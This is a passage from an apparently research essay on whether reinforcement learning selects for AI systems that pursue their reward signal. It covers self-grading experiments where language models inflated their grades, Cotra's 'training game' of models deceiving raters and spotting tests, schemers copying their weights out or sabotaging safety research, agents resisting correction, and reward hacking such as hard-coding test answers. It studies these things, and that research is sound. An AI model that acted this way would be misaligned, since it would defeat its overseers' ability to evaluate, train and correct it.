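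The video games show that a capable agent must learn from the score, but not that it must want the score. A new employee may study her manager's comments to find out what the firm needs, and she would learn nothing by forging them. Similarly, an agent that used the number on the box as evidence about the world would treat the piece of paper as blocking its view. The deeper motive therefore matters once the agent can choose between the box and the camera. But an agent that treats reward as evidence is not safe by default. Everitt and Hutter found that theirs reduced to an ordinary reward maximiser until they restricted its actions.

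### Language models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports an experiment that gave language models direct control of their scores. It first proves a result about an ideal agent. Tampering is always available to this agent and always gives a reward of 1, while honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. Tampering is then worth at least 1 − r more than honest work at every step, whatever the discount factor. If honest work earns at most 0.8, for example, even an agent that cares only about its next reward will tamper. The proof leaves out the drawbacks of tampering and the risk of being caught, which are the main points in dispute over Assumptions 4 to 6.

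The researchers then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used the basic policy-gradient method with a running-average baseline. They compared three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answered, and an external measure of accuracy set its reward.
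- **Honest:** the model answered and then graded its own answer, but the external measure still set its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answered and graded itself in the same way, and its own grade was its reward.

The difference was largest on summarisation. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The models overrated their summaries even when the grade did not affect their reward, and letting the grade set the reward raised inflation by another 0.37.

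The accuracy figures for summaries are ROUGE scores, which measure how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low score, so some of the 0.55 may come from comparing a model's assessment of its own work with a much harsher scale. This matters less for the comparison between the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, because both used the same prompts and the same measure.

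Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. In the Honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. The researchers suggest that tampering is more attractive on ambiguous tasks because a model is less confident of earning a good score honestly.

Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right in the Selfgrade condition while inflating its grades. The researchers suggest that capable models may treat good work and tampering as additive sources of reward, but in this condition a correct answer earned nothing unless the model also gave itself a higher grade for it. Mistral may already have been able to add single digits, and training put little pressure on it to stop answering correctly.

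The experiment shows that if developers let a model's own grade set its reward, training will teach it to give high grades. This is a practical warning for developers who have models evaluate themselves, but it is weak support for the claim that a capable agent would seize control of its score. The researchers gave the models that control, so the models didn't have to discover it, test it or keep it from anyone. Training would also have reinforced high grades whether or not the models wanted anything. A closer test would train a model only on an outside grader's scores, then let it discover a way to set the score itself and see whether it used it.

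## The case that training selects for signal maximisers

The argument about the box and the camera matters only if training produces signal maximisers in the first place. The main reason to expect that it does is an argument about selection, with four premises:

1. Graders are imperfect, so a high score and good work sometimes come apart.
2. Where they come apart, a system that pursues the score earns more than one that does what its designers intended.
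3. Pursuing the score is a single rule that works in every training environment, whereas training has to build narrower habits one environment at a time.
4. Training strengthens whatever leads to higher reward.

The fourth premise is a loose statement of the policy-gradient update. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) similarly concludes that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. One of its examples is the goal of maximising the number that a human supervisor records. As with the box and the camera, training could in principle reinforce this goal even if the designers specified the reward perfectly.

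Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Redwood Research says that current systems routinely hard-code test answers, train on the test set and play down problems to score well. But an imperfect grader is not enough to establish the second premise. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a grader that makes random mistakes. Accuracy keeps improving as long as the grader passes a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and falls only when it passes a larger share of wrong ones. If a test suite passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of faulty ones, training still favours correct programs.

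The second premise therefore holds only if the grader makes mistakes that a policy can find and repeat. If one kind of faulty program passes every time, it earns more reward than correct code that passes 90% of the time, however accurate the grader is on average.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) put models in environments with exploitable flaws. The models often learned the exploits, sometimes while their ordinary performance held steady or improved, and the exploits carried over to other tasks "in structured but limited ways". A competent model that pursued only the score should exploit any flaw it understood, so the limits on transfer suggest these models had learned something narrower.

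### What a rare conflict is worth

Training can select between two goals only in episodes where they lead to different scores. Suppose the score and the designers' intentions conflict in 10 of 1,000 training episodes, and pursuing the score earns 1 extra point each time. The signal maximiser then earns 10 points more than a system with the intended goal, an average of 0.01 per episode. Both systems earn the same in the other 990 episodes, so there the reward does not favour either one.

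An advantage of 0.01 points per episode may be enough for training to select for signal maximisers if training is long and nothing pushes the other way. But a small penalty can cancel it. If developers deduct 0.02 points for the extra reasoning whenever a model thinks about its grader, a model that does so in every episode loses 20 points over 1,000 episodes and gains only 10. A model that thinks about the grader only when something looks odd loses much less, but it has to detect the odd cases. Failed attempts to exploit a conflict can also cancel the advantage. If each success gains a point and each failure loses one, a model that fails half the time gains nothing overall.

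A system that had learned ten narrow tricks, one for each conflict, would earn the same 10 points. The arithmetic therefore counts against the intended goal, but it doesn't favour the signal maximiser over a collection of tricks. The argument relies on the third premise for that.

### The training game

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Ajeya Cotra, 2022) presents an influential early version of the argument as a scenario. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning on a wide range of difficult tasks, with much of the reward coming from human ratings. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this training method is enough to produce a model that can automate scientific research, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety precautions. She adopted the first and third assumptions as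 a starting point for discussion and did not claim that they were true.

Alex would learn a great deal about its own situation. Human ratings contain information about what raters notice and like, and a model that does machine-learning research has to understand how developers train models. Cotra expects "I am a machine learning model" to be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall.

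Alex would then "play the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible to its raters and knowingly going against their intentions whenever that earned more reward. Cotra gives the example of an Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If it worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding the discovery than for announcing it. She thinks it would be very surprising if today's developers had no mistaken beliefs of this kind. Raters may also overvalue quick fixes that cause problems later.

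The main step in her argument is that straightforward honesty never earns more reward than playing the training game. If Alex can see that deception would earn more reward in even a few training situations, playing the training game earns more overall. If developers remove every such situation, the two strategies earn the same. More careful raters would change which behaviour earns reward, but Alex would adapt to them. If Magma tested Alex with tempting situations, Alex would have a reason to work out when it was being tested.

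Some people replied to Cotra that honesty might be a simpler or more natural strategy for training to find, even if it earned slightly less reward. She thinks it is risky to assume that deep learning will be powerful enough to produce a model like Alex but too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more. In Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*, she says she would change her mind substantially if researchers made many correct predictions, in different domains, that a model would learn a specific, more natural behaviour instead of the rewarded one. For example, they would first show that a model could recognise the colour red, then choose a reward for approaching red objects and predict in advance that the model would approach purple objects instead.

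Cotra's comparison concerns strategies that Alex already has available, and a model in real training may never try the one that earns the most reward. Playing the training game is also a behaviour that a schemer would show as readily as a signal maximiser. Cotra accepts this, and argues that Alex would eventually try to take control whether it wanted reward or something else, so her conclusion about danger doesn't require Alex to be a signal maximiser.

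### Which motives cause their own selection

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model is a more general account, in which signal maximisers are one of several possible results. They treat an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect the system's actions. A pattern might be as simple as a circuit that makes a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some. A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions depend on it, and training selects a pattern by increasing that influence.

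For the coding agent, they draw a causal diagram. Its main path runs roughly as follows:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

To predict how a motive will fare, one places its target on the diagram and asks what a competent system would do to reach it. One then follows the arrows from those actions to influence in deployment. An agent that wants to pass only the correct tests does fairly well, but it misses the reward for faulty tests and for whatever else the reward model happens to like. In this simplified diagram, three kinds of motive miss nothing:

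- **Fitness-seekers**, including signal maximisers, want reward or the influence it brings.
- **Schemers** want something further along the path.
- **Patchworks** of narrower motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call "optimal kludges", can do as well if the mix is right. They mention a model at Anthropic that cared about reward hacking in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

A schemer gets the maximum reward only while performing well is the best way to reach its goal. If it tries to copy its weights out of the company, or deliberately does poor safety research, it may lose the influence it was trying to gain. It may also mistake a test for a real opportunity and reveal itself.

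An AI with the motive that developers intend usually earns less than the maximum reward, because a flawed grader sometimes rewards disobedience. Developers can narrow this gap by improving the grader or by changing the instructions to match what it rewards. If the training prompt permits special-casing the tests, an agent that does so is still following instructions, so training is less likely to weaken its motive to follow them.

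The argument that training favours a general motive over a patchwork of narrow ones depends on what happens in new environments. Suppose a coding agent has learned one trick for visible tests and another for its reward model, and developers then add a third kind of grader on which neither trick works. If the agent also has some tendency to work out what the new grader rewards and act on it, that tendency earns reward at once, and training strengthens it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with the way language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorising their training text. A commenter replied that language models do memorise some passages word for word, and that the share of text they memorise appears to grow as models get larger. Developers may also use so few kinds of grader that a handful of narrow motives covers them all.

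### What decides between motives that earn the same

If several motives earn the maximum reward, reward alone does not determine which one training selects. Mallen and Shlegeris call the other considerations "implicit priors", by analogy with Bayesian inference, where the final probability of a hypothesis depends on how likely it was before the evidence and how well it fits the evidence.

Today's language models get much of their prior from pretraining, in which they learn to imitate human text. Many probably finish reinforcement learning without some of the hacks that selection would favour, because they never tried them. Developers can also make the intended motive prominent early on, for example by describing it in documents the model learns from.

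Simplicity favours general motives, because a network may need fewer parameters to store one motive that works in every situation than dozens that each work in only one. This argument supports signal maximisers and schemers about equally over systems with a patchwork of narrow motives.

A count of possible goals favours schemers, because a huge number of long-term goals would each give a system a reason to perform well in training, while there are few kinds of fitness-seeker. A commenter correctly objected that this count is not a valid argument without some account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. If each of 1,000 scheming goals had a one-in-a-million chance of emerging, their combined chance would be about 0.1%, and a single signal-maximising goal with a 1% chance would be ten times as likely.

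Speed, however, favours signal maximisers over schemers. A schemer has to reason from its distant goal to deployment, and from deployment to its current score. A signal maximiser can start from the score, and a model acting on habit needs even less reasoning. Another commenter suggested that speed is part of selection, since slowness should matter only if it lowers reward. That is true of a penalty on long answers, but the number of layers in a network also limits how many steps of reasoning fit into a single pass through it, whatever the reward.

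Redwood Research suggests that a schemer could become a fitness-seeker through atrophy, which is the argument most specific to signal maximisers. During training a schemer may never need to do anything except earn reward, so the extra reasoning that would make it act differently elsewhere goes unused and could disappear. This is plausible, but something would have to remove the unused reasoning. The basic policy-gradient update does not, on average, push against reasoning that never changes an action or a reward, though a penalty on length or a general pressure towards smaller weights might.

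The starting mix of motives also matters, and here there is a mathematical result. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, represent a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

π_w(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), with wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and wᵢ is the share of policy i. Training adjusts the numbers ηᵢ, which can take any value. If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i, the average reward of the mixture is J = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, and following its gradient gives

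dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − J)

A policy's share grows when it earns more than the average reward, and it grows faster if the model already uses that policy often. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the share of every policy with less than the highest reward eventually falls to zero. They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the more common one to the less common one keeps growing. Therefore, if a signal maximiser and a schemer earn the same reward, training magnifies the early lead of whichever is more common.

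Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) uses the same rule to compare faithful work, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, with a hack that always succeeds. Suppose the model at first fails outright in 90% of attempts, works faithfully in 9% and hacks in 1%. The average reward is 0.082. The push towards faithful work is 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.082), or about 0.065, while the push towards the hack is 0.01 × (1 − 0.082), or about 0.009. Faithful work therefore becomes dominant first, although its average reward is lower than the hack's. Once nearly every attempt is faithful, the average reward is about 0.8 and only the hack scores above it, so with enough further training the hack becomes dominant instead.

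That last step assumes that the model keeps trying the hack. If it tries the hack once in a million attempts and the run contains 100,000 attempts, the hack will probably never appear for training to reinforce. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a related case where a model gets caught at a hack early, stops trying it, and never finds a subtler version that would have earned more reward. They think such path dependence is somewhat plausible and would make their own theoretical model much less useful.

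Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the mixture idea on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They labelled multiple-choice science questions either A or B and used 1,500 example answers to teach the model to respond as one of two characters, with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers under label A only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B.

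In this experiment, training on reward selected one of two existing dispositions, and the model also adopted that disposition's behaviour under label B. According to the selection argument, a signal maximiser would spread in the same way. But the researchers had put Alice and Bob into the model beforehand, so the experiment cannot show whether ordinary models contain a signal-maximising disposition that training could select.

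### Diversity and transfer

The third premise implies that the number of environments should matter, since a general rule is worth more when there are more places to use it. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into a mathematical toy model. It divides a model's attempts into those in which it reasons about wanting reward, and acts on this, and those in which it does not. If p is the probability of the first kind, the expected reward in one environment is

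p · s_R + (1 − p) · s_L

The reward-seeking skill, s_R, is the average reward when the model reasons about reward. The local skill, s_L, is the average reward when it relies on habits suited to the environment. The difference s_R − s_L is the skill gap. A skill's learnability is how quickly it improves with use, and transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to another. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, so reward-seeking has to become common before the local skill catches up. In a single environment, it can do this by starting with a large enough skill gap or by improving much faster than the local skill.

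A simplified example illustrates the effect of adding environments. Suppose reward-seeking starts with a share p of 0.1% and succeeds 90% of the time, while local habits succeed 60% of the time. Its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by the difference in success rates, 0.3, per unit of time until time 10, when local habits catch up. The log-odds rise from about −6.9 to about −3.9, which corresponds to a final share of about 2%.

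Now suppose there are 100 such environments, and each passes on 5% of any increase in reward-seeking to each of the others. The log-odds grow 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times as fast, so they rise by about 17.9 instead of 3, and nearly every attempt becomes reward-seeking.

This result assumes that local skills do not transfer. If they do, practice in one environment also closes the gap sooner in the others:

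| Transfer of local skill between each pair | Time at which the gap closes | Final share of reward-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 2% |

If local skill transfers as well as reward-seeking does, the 100 environments make no difference. The prediction therefore depends on reward-seeking transferring better than local skill. That is doubtful for a coding agent, because skill at finding bugs is useful in almost every project.

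The illustration also overstates how fast a rare motive would spread, because it lets the log-odds grow at the full rate from the start. Under the equations of Barzdukas and colleagues, growth also depends on how often the model tries the motive. At a share of 0.001, growth would start about 500 times slower. Even with no transfer of local skill, reward-seeking would then need about 3,400 environments to reach half of all attempts, compared with 28 under the illustration's simpler rule. With a starting share ten times smaller, it would need about ten times as many.

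*Physics of RL* reports that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and that the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In the post's simulations with environments that differ from one another, reward-seeking again rose with the number of environments, assuming that it helps on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills.

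The post openly assumes that every attempt falls into one of two categories, that transfer adds linearly, and that reward-seeking is a single quantity. It also assumes that getting better at a task by habit does not help a model that reasons about reward. The post calls this last assumption unrealistic and notes that dropping it would make reward-seeking easier to reach, because a reward-seeking model could use the habits too.

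Højmark and colleagues measured a growing tendency to follow the grader over one training run of o3, but a single run cannot isolate the effect of diversity. *Physics of RL* calls checking the assumptions in existing runs hopeless and proposes building small models to test them. Researchers would first train a model to reason about reward fairly often, in environments where this helped by a known amount. They would then run reinforcement learning on one environment at a time, measure what carried over to the rest, and repeat the training on larger and larger sets. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should need less of a head start as the sets grow.

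One commenter wanted the model to include how much training each skill requires. If reward-seeking generalises and local skills do not, learning reward-seeking takes less training than learning hundreds of local skills, and training should favour it from almost any starting point. But if thinking about reward only helps an AI that already has the local skill, the AI would do better to work on the local skill. The same commenter pointed out that generality does not distinguish reward-seeking, since arithmetic is also useful in many environments. Diverse training might favour arithmetic, careful reading and good planning just as much.

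### Planning and the grader

Steven Byrnes, in comments on *Physics of RL*, questions what its two boxes contain. He imagines an agent that developers reward for a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent may or may not plan ahead. Separately, it may treat the process that calculates its reward as something it could change, or act as though that process were fixed. This gives four combinations, all of them bad for the user:

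| | Treats the grading process as changeable | Treats the grading process as fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Plans ahead** | Plots to seize its reward signal and set it as high as possible | Plots to force the user to exercise for ever and to stop anyone from interfering |
| **Doesn't plan ahead** | Alters its reward slightly by chance, and training reinforces this until it is a reliable habit | Stumbles on threatening the user, and training reinforces the threats |

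Byrnes thinks the toy model merges two of these combinations into "reward-seeking" and "not reward-seeking" and leaves out the others. The author had earlier explained to him that the model was meant to contrast taking actions that happen to earn reward with thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. The toy model doesn't specify whether a system thinks of reward as what its grader wants, as whatever will update its weights, or as a number in memory.

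Byrnes's distinction limits what the selection argument can establish. When the score conflicts with the designers' intentions, training rewards a model for predicting its grader, and a model can do that while treating the grader as fixed. Cohen's argument needs a system that would also change the grading process if it could. Training directly favours that disposition only in episodes where the system can tamper successfully, and developers try to prevent such episodes.

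## The case that training produces other goals

The selection argument starts from the goals a system might have and asks which of them would earn the most reward. Alex Turner starts from what a single update does to the network. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that training can produce a system that gets plenty of reward and cares mainly about something else. His argument has roughly five steps:

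1. Reward is a number that multiplies an update, and the system need not perceive it.
2. The update strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action.
3. What led to the action usually concerned the task, such as recognising a piece of rubbish and picking it up.
4. If an agent has never tried tampering with its reward, no update has strengthened tampering.
5. By the time the agent understands tampering, it has other goals. It can foresee that tampering would change them, so it may choose not to.

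In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, the basic method described earlier, and PPO. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly, without building a model of the world to plan with.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. In a comment on the essay, Richard Ngo says he had reached a similar view, but that Turner has "stated it far too strongly". The disagreements begin with the second step.

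### What an update strengthens

Turner imagines someone who presses a button to update a robot's network whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The network is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin at that moment, so the update strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". The robot may later work out that the button causes updates, but Turner sees no reason why it would then want to press the button, since it has never acted in order to cause an update.

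One objection is that an early robot might also think "putting this away will bring reward", and the update would strengthen that thought too. Turner responds by asking why it wouldn't just as easily think "putting this away will make the wall blue", if the room happened to be blue.

But an update can strengthen a signal that had no effect on the action. Suppose the robot's tendency to pick something up is a weighted sum of two signals, "rubbish ahead" and "this will score well". Both signals are on, with weights of 2 and 0, so only the first has any effect, and the robot picks up the rubbish with probability 0.88. After a reward of 1, the basic policy-gradient method adds the same amount to both weights, 0.12 times the learning rate. The signal about the score now influences the robot a little. In November 2022, Turner corrected his essay, which had said that reward reinforces the computations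 that came before it. That is not true of policy-gradient methods in general.

A signal for blue walls would gain weight in the same way, but only in blue rooms, while a signal about the score could be active in every task. Turner accepts that training on varied tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward through many of them, but he argues that it would select just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

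Turner's question about blue walls is fair for a robot that starts with random parameters and has no concept of reward. But a pretrained language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this case. He has since withdrawn his argument that systems learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal.

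A pretrained model's habit of thinking about its grader could also become more common during training without improving its answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses training that maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If a trait is over-represented among the original model's high-reward answers, stronger optimisation makes it more common. In the ideal solution, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 20% of answers mention the grader, and their average factor is twice that of the rest. Their share rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third, even if mentioning the grader did nothing to improve them.

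### Selection for reward and for what goes with it

Turner also replies to the selection argument. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects.

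Turner also points out that people, who learn partly from rewards in their own brains, don't simply try to maximise those rewards. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls this weak evidence, because much more goes on in human brains than a search for high-reward behaviour. He thinks evolution is a much stronger argument for Turner's view. But the comparison with evolution is weaker for language models, because they already have a concept of reward that training could turn into a goal. Our distant ancestors had no such concept of genetic fitness.

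The example of the red object depends on how often reward and task completion differ. In the comments on Turner's essay, Lukas Finnveden contrasts a case where the two match almost perfectly unless the AI seizes control of its reward with one where small differences are everywhere. For example, an AI that learns from human ratings may almost always score slightly higher by working out what the raters will like. Finnveden finds Turner's conclusion much less plausible in the second case, which is also more realistic for a coding agent with a reward model. Steven Byrnes replies that other pressures in training could still favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

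Turner expects trained systems to have some interest in reward, though a weaker, secondary one, like the interest people take in pleasure. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Ngo argues that a system that wants reward as a means to other things might well come to want it for its own sake, because the line between the two is blurry in people. This is plausible, although a person can value money as a means for a lifetime without caring about it for its own sake.

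### Actions the agent never tries

Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how much reward each situation can lead to and passes high values back to the situations that come before. If a drug on the far side of the world brings a reward of 1,000 after 50 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, that reward is worth about 5 at the start, so the agent will give up an immediate reward of 1 to get the drug.

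Turner objects that these theorems don't apply to agents in the real world, because an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A real agent may never try tampering, just as most people never try heroin. He recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can understand what pressing the button would do to it.

Wei Dai suggested how an agent might come to pursue reward anyway. If developers include the reward in the agent's input, a curious agent may notice that the number depends on its behaviour and consider trying to raise it. Dai thought that even if the agent decided against this at first, training would tend to change its decision, because trying to raise the number would bring more reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped to shape the essay, replied that training can't push an agent towards a decision it never tries.

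Oliver Sourbut mostly agreed with Pope, but pointed out that an untried action can become more likely as a side effect of what the agent learns about similar ones. For example, a coding agent that earns reward by editing test files might edit the score log the first time it gets access. Sourbut also noted that designers build reinforcement-learning algorithms to explore.

Another commenter proposed a test. An agent does a simple task in a grid, and an automatic system then sets some buttons in a distant part of the grid. The pattern of the buttons determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the pattern matches how well the agent did, and in the other 1% it is random, so the agent could gain only slightly by setting the buttons itself. The commenter expected a plain policy-gradient agent to learn the task and leave the buttons alone, as long as random presses usually had very bad results, but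 expected Agent57, a DeepMind system built to explore, to find the buttons and use them.

The commenter's reason was that techniques for solving hard exploration problems also make an agent act as though reward motivates it. One such problem is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where points come only after a long series of correct moves. Turner said he might make similar predictions but doubted that an agent would want to press a button it came to understand only late in training.

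Even if Turner is right about tampering, the fourth step gives less protection against milder forms of reward-seeking. A coding agent only needs to occasionally try something like returning the tests' expected answers, which models already do, rather than discover how to rewrite its reward.

### Avoiding a change of values

The fifth step relies on the agent's foresight. In a story that one commenter wrote and Turner approved, training first teaches an agent to be honest and kind. The agent then predicts that tricking a human would win approval and that training would reinforce the trick. It avoids even coming close to tricking the human, so that training doesn't turn it into an agent that tricks people.

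Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lindner about MONA, doubts this story. He thinks training in a complicated environment should also reinforce a habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and he expects this habit to lead the agent towards manipulation. Turner thinks bad experiences would teach the agent to try only new things that seemed unlikely to change its values for the worse. For comparison, he says he is curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime.

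Another commenter argued that an agent that can predict how an update will change it must also be able to predict reward, and would pursue the larger reward. This assumes that the agent wants reward, which Turner disputes, because an agent can predict a reward without wanting it. Turner replied that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before anyone knew the brain had a reward system.

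People are mixed evidence, since some do become addicted to heroin. Matthew Gray, another commenter, finds it worrying that this happens at all. Turner is more hopeful because people vary, which suggests to him that someone who understood the causes of that variation could make such outcomes very rare.

The agent in this story resembles the one Everitt and colleagues designed to judge every plan by its current reward function, and like that agent, it could resist its developers' corrections. Pope expects an AI to want control of the reward button so that it can prevent updates it wouldn't endorse. Such an AI would resist correction even though it had no interest in reward. Turner's argument is therefore a reason to expect other goals, but those goals may not be safe.

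### Agents that plan, and agents that learn to

Byrnes largely agrees with Turner, although he has in mind agents that plan with a learned model of the world and judge each plan with a learned value function. In his comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he says he would make only the weaker claim that an agent need not end up trying to maximise its reward. If completing the task and getting reward go together in the first few examples an agent meets, the agent might come to like the idea of either one or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. An agent that comes to like completing the task may later avoid anything that would change that preference, as in the examples of the button and the wire.

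One commenter pointed out that designers can instead use the same reward signal to train a model that predicts reward, and then have the agent choose whatever action the model scores highest. Such an agent acts much more like a maximiser. Both designs score plans with a learned function, so they differ mainly in how they score a plan unlike any they have tried. Byrnes's value function gives a low score to an untried drug that the agent does not want to take, whereas a reward predictor that accurately models the drug's effects gives it a high score.

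An answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's claim fails even for model-free methods, because they can produce a network that learns to track reward on its own. If only the left of two levers gives reward, a simple network with no inputs learns to pull left. It keeps pulling left if the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers. The experimenter could instead use the same method to train a network with memory, giving it its past rewards as input and swapping the levers from time to time. This network learns to switch levers after a few failures, and keeps doing so after training ends and its parameters are fixed.

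The number of failures after which the network should change levers depends on the probabilities it has learned. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 70% of the time, the bad one 30% of the time, and the odds start at 50 to 1 against a recent swap. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 7/3. Four failures multiply them by about 30 and five by about 69, so a swap becomes more likely than not after the fifth failure, and the network should then change levers.

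The example shows that a method without planning can produce a system that models its rewards and acts to increase them. But pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task here, so the network can't face a choice between reward and task completion. The network also sees its past rewards, which a language model normally doesn't. The same answer describes a closer parallel, in which an input shows which lever will give a reward. The network would learn to read that input and would never need to pull the wrong lever, much as a coding agent might learn to read the grading script.

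### Coins, cheese and coloured crosses

Several experiments have produced agents that pursue something other than what earned them reward. In the best known, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new situations a system competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that putting the coin elsewhere in 2% of the training levels prevented the problem.

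Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when such levels are rarer. In one of their environments, a mouse earns 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner misses at most 0.01 of reward per level on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can't rule out this behaviour. The researchers proved a general version of this result.

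They also proved that a different training objective would solve the problem. A policy's regret on a level is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward there. In minimax regret training, an adversary keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, and the policy learns to reduce it. The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse almost only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, since its regret there can be close to 1 instead of 0.01.

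In practice, ordinary training failed in the corner environment until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% when the mouse had to collect keys to open chests, and about 1% when the cheese usually sat on a dish. All the regret-based methods worked in the corner environment when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest, which edited levels and was given the best possible reward for each, worked in all three environments whenever the training mix included any informative levels, even one in 100,000. But when this method had to estimate the best possible reward, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests, because the mouse had seldom done well enough on the informative levels to show what reward was possible.

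The researchers assume that the reward is right whenever the goals lead to different behaviour. If it is wrong, the same method could make matters worse. An adversary that selects for high regret would choose projects on which a coding agent received less reward for an honest repair than for a faked one, and training on those projects would teach the agent to fake repairs.

These results don't fully distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. If the coin was always on the right in training, an agent that wanted reward but mistakenly thought it came from reaching the right-hand end would behave the same way. The later results are somewhat stronger evidence that the agent didn't want reward, because some of the mouse's training levels showed what earned reward.

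Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked how a goal from one stage of training affects the next. They trained 12 agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then retrained copies of each on eight possible objects, for 108 agents in total. Each agent earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. They tested the agents in mazes with two objects, running each of 276 pairs 100 times.

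Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage after the second stage had finished, even for features that the second object lacked.

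Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's worth is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the current object's worth to a fixed level by adjusting only the values of that object's features. In a simplified version, all values start at 0 and change at the same rate, and the current object's values must add up to 4 by the end of each stage.

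| Training order | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Black cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, red is worth 2 when the second stage begins, so the agent has less to learn about diamonds. It ends up preferring a black cross to a black diamond, although its latest reward came from a diamond. If the stages are run in the opposite order, the preference reverses. The experiment did find such effects, but they were fairly small, since a version of the model that ignored training order predicted the agents' choices nearly as well. The researchers also trained only one agent for each sequence and used only one type of network.

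The second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so no reward or penalty acted against the old preference, and it remained. This fits Turner's account of goals as the product of past reinforcement. However, the networks were small, took only pictures of mazes as input, and had no evident way to represent a grader. The results show that training can leave other goals in place, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in language models that know about reward.

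### Strategies that get an early lead

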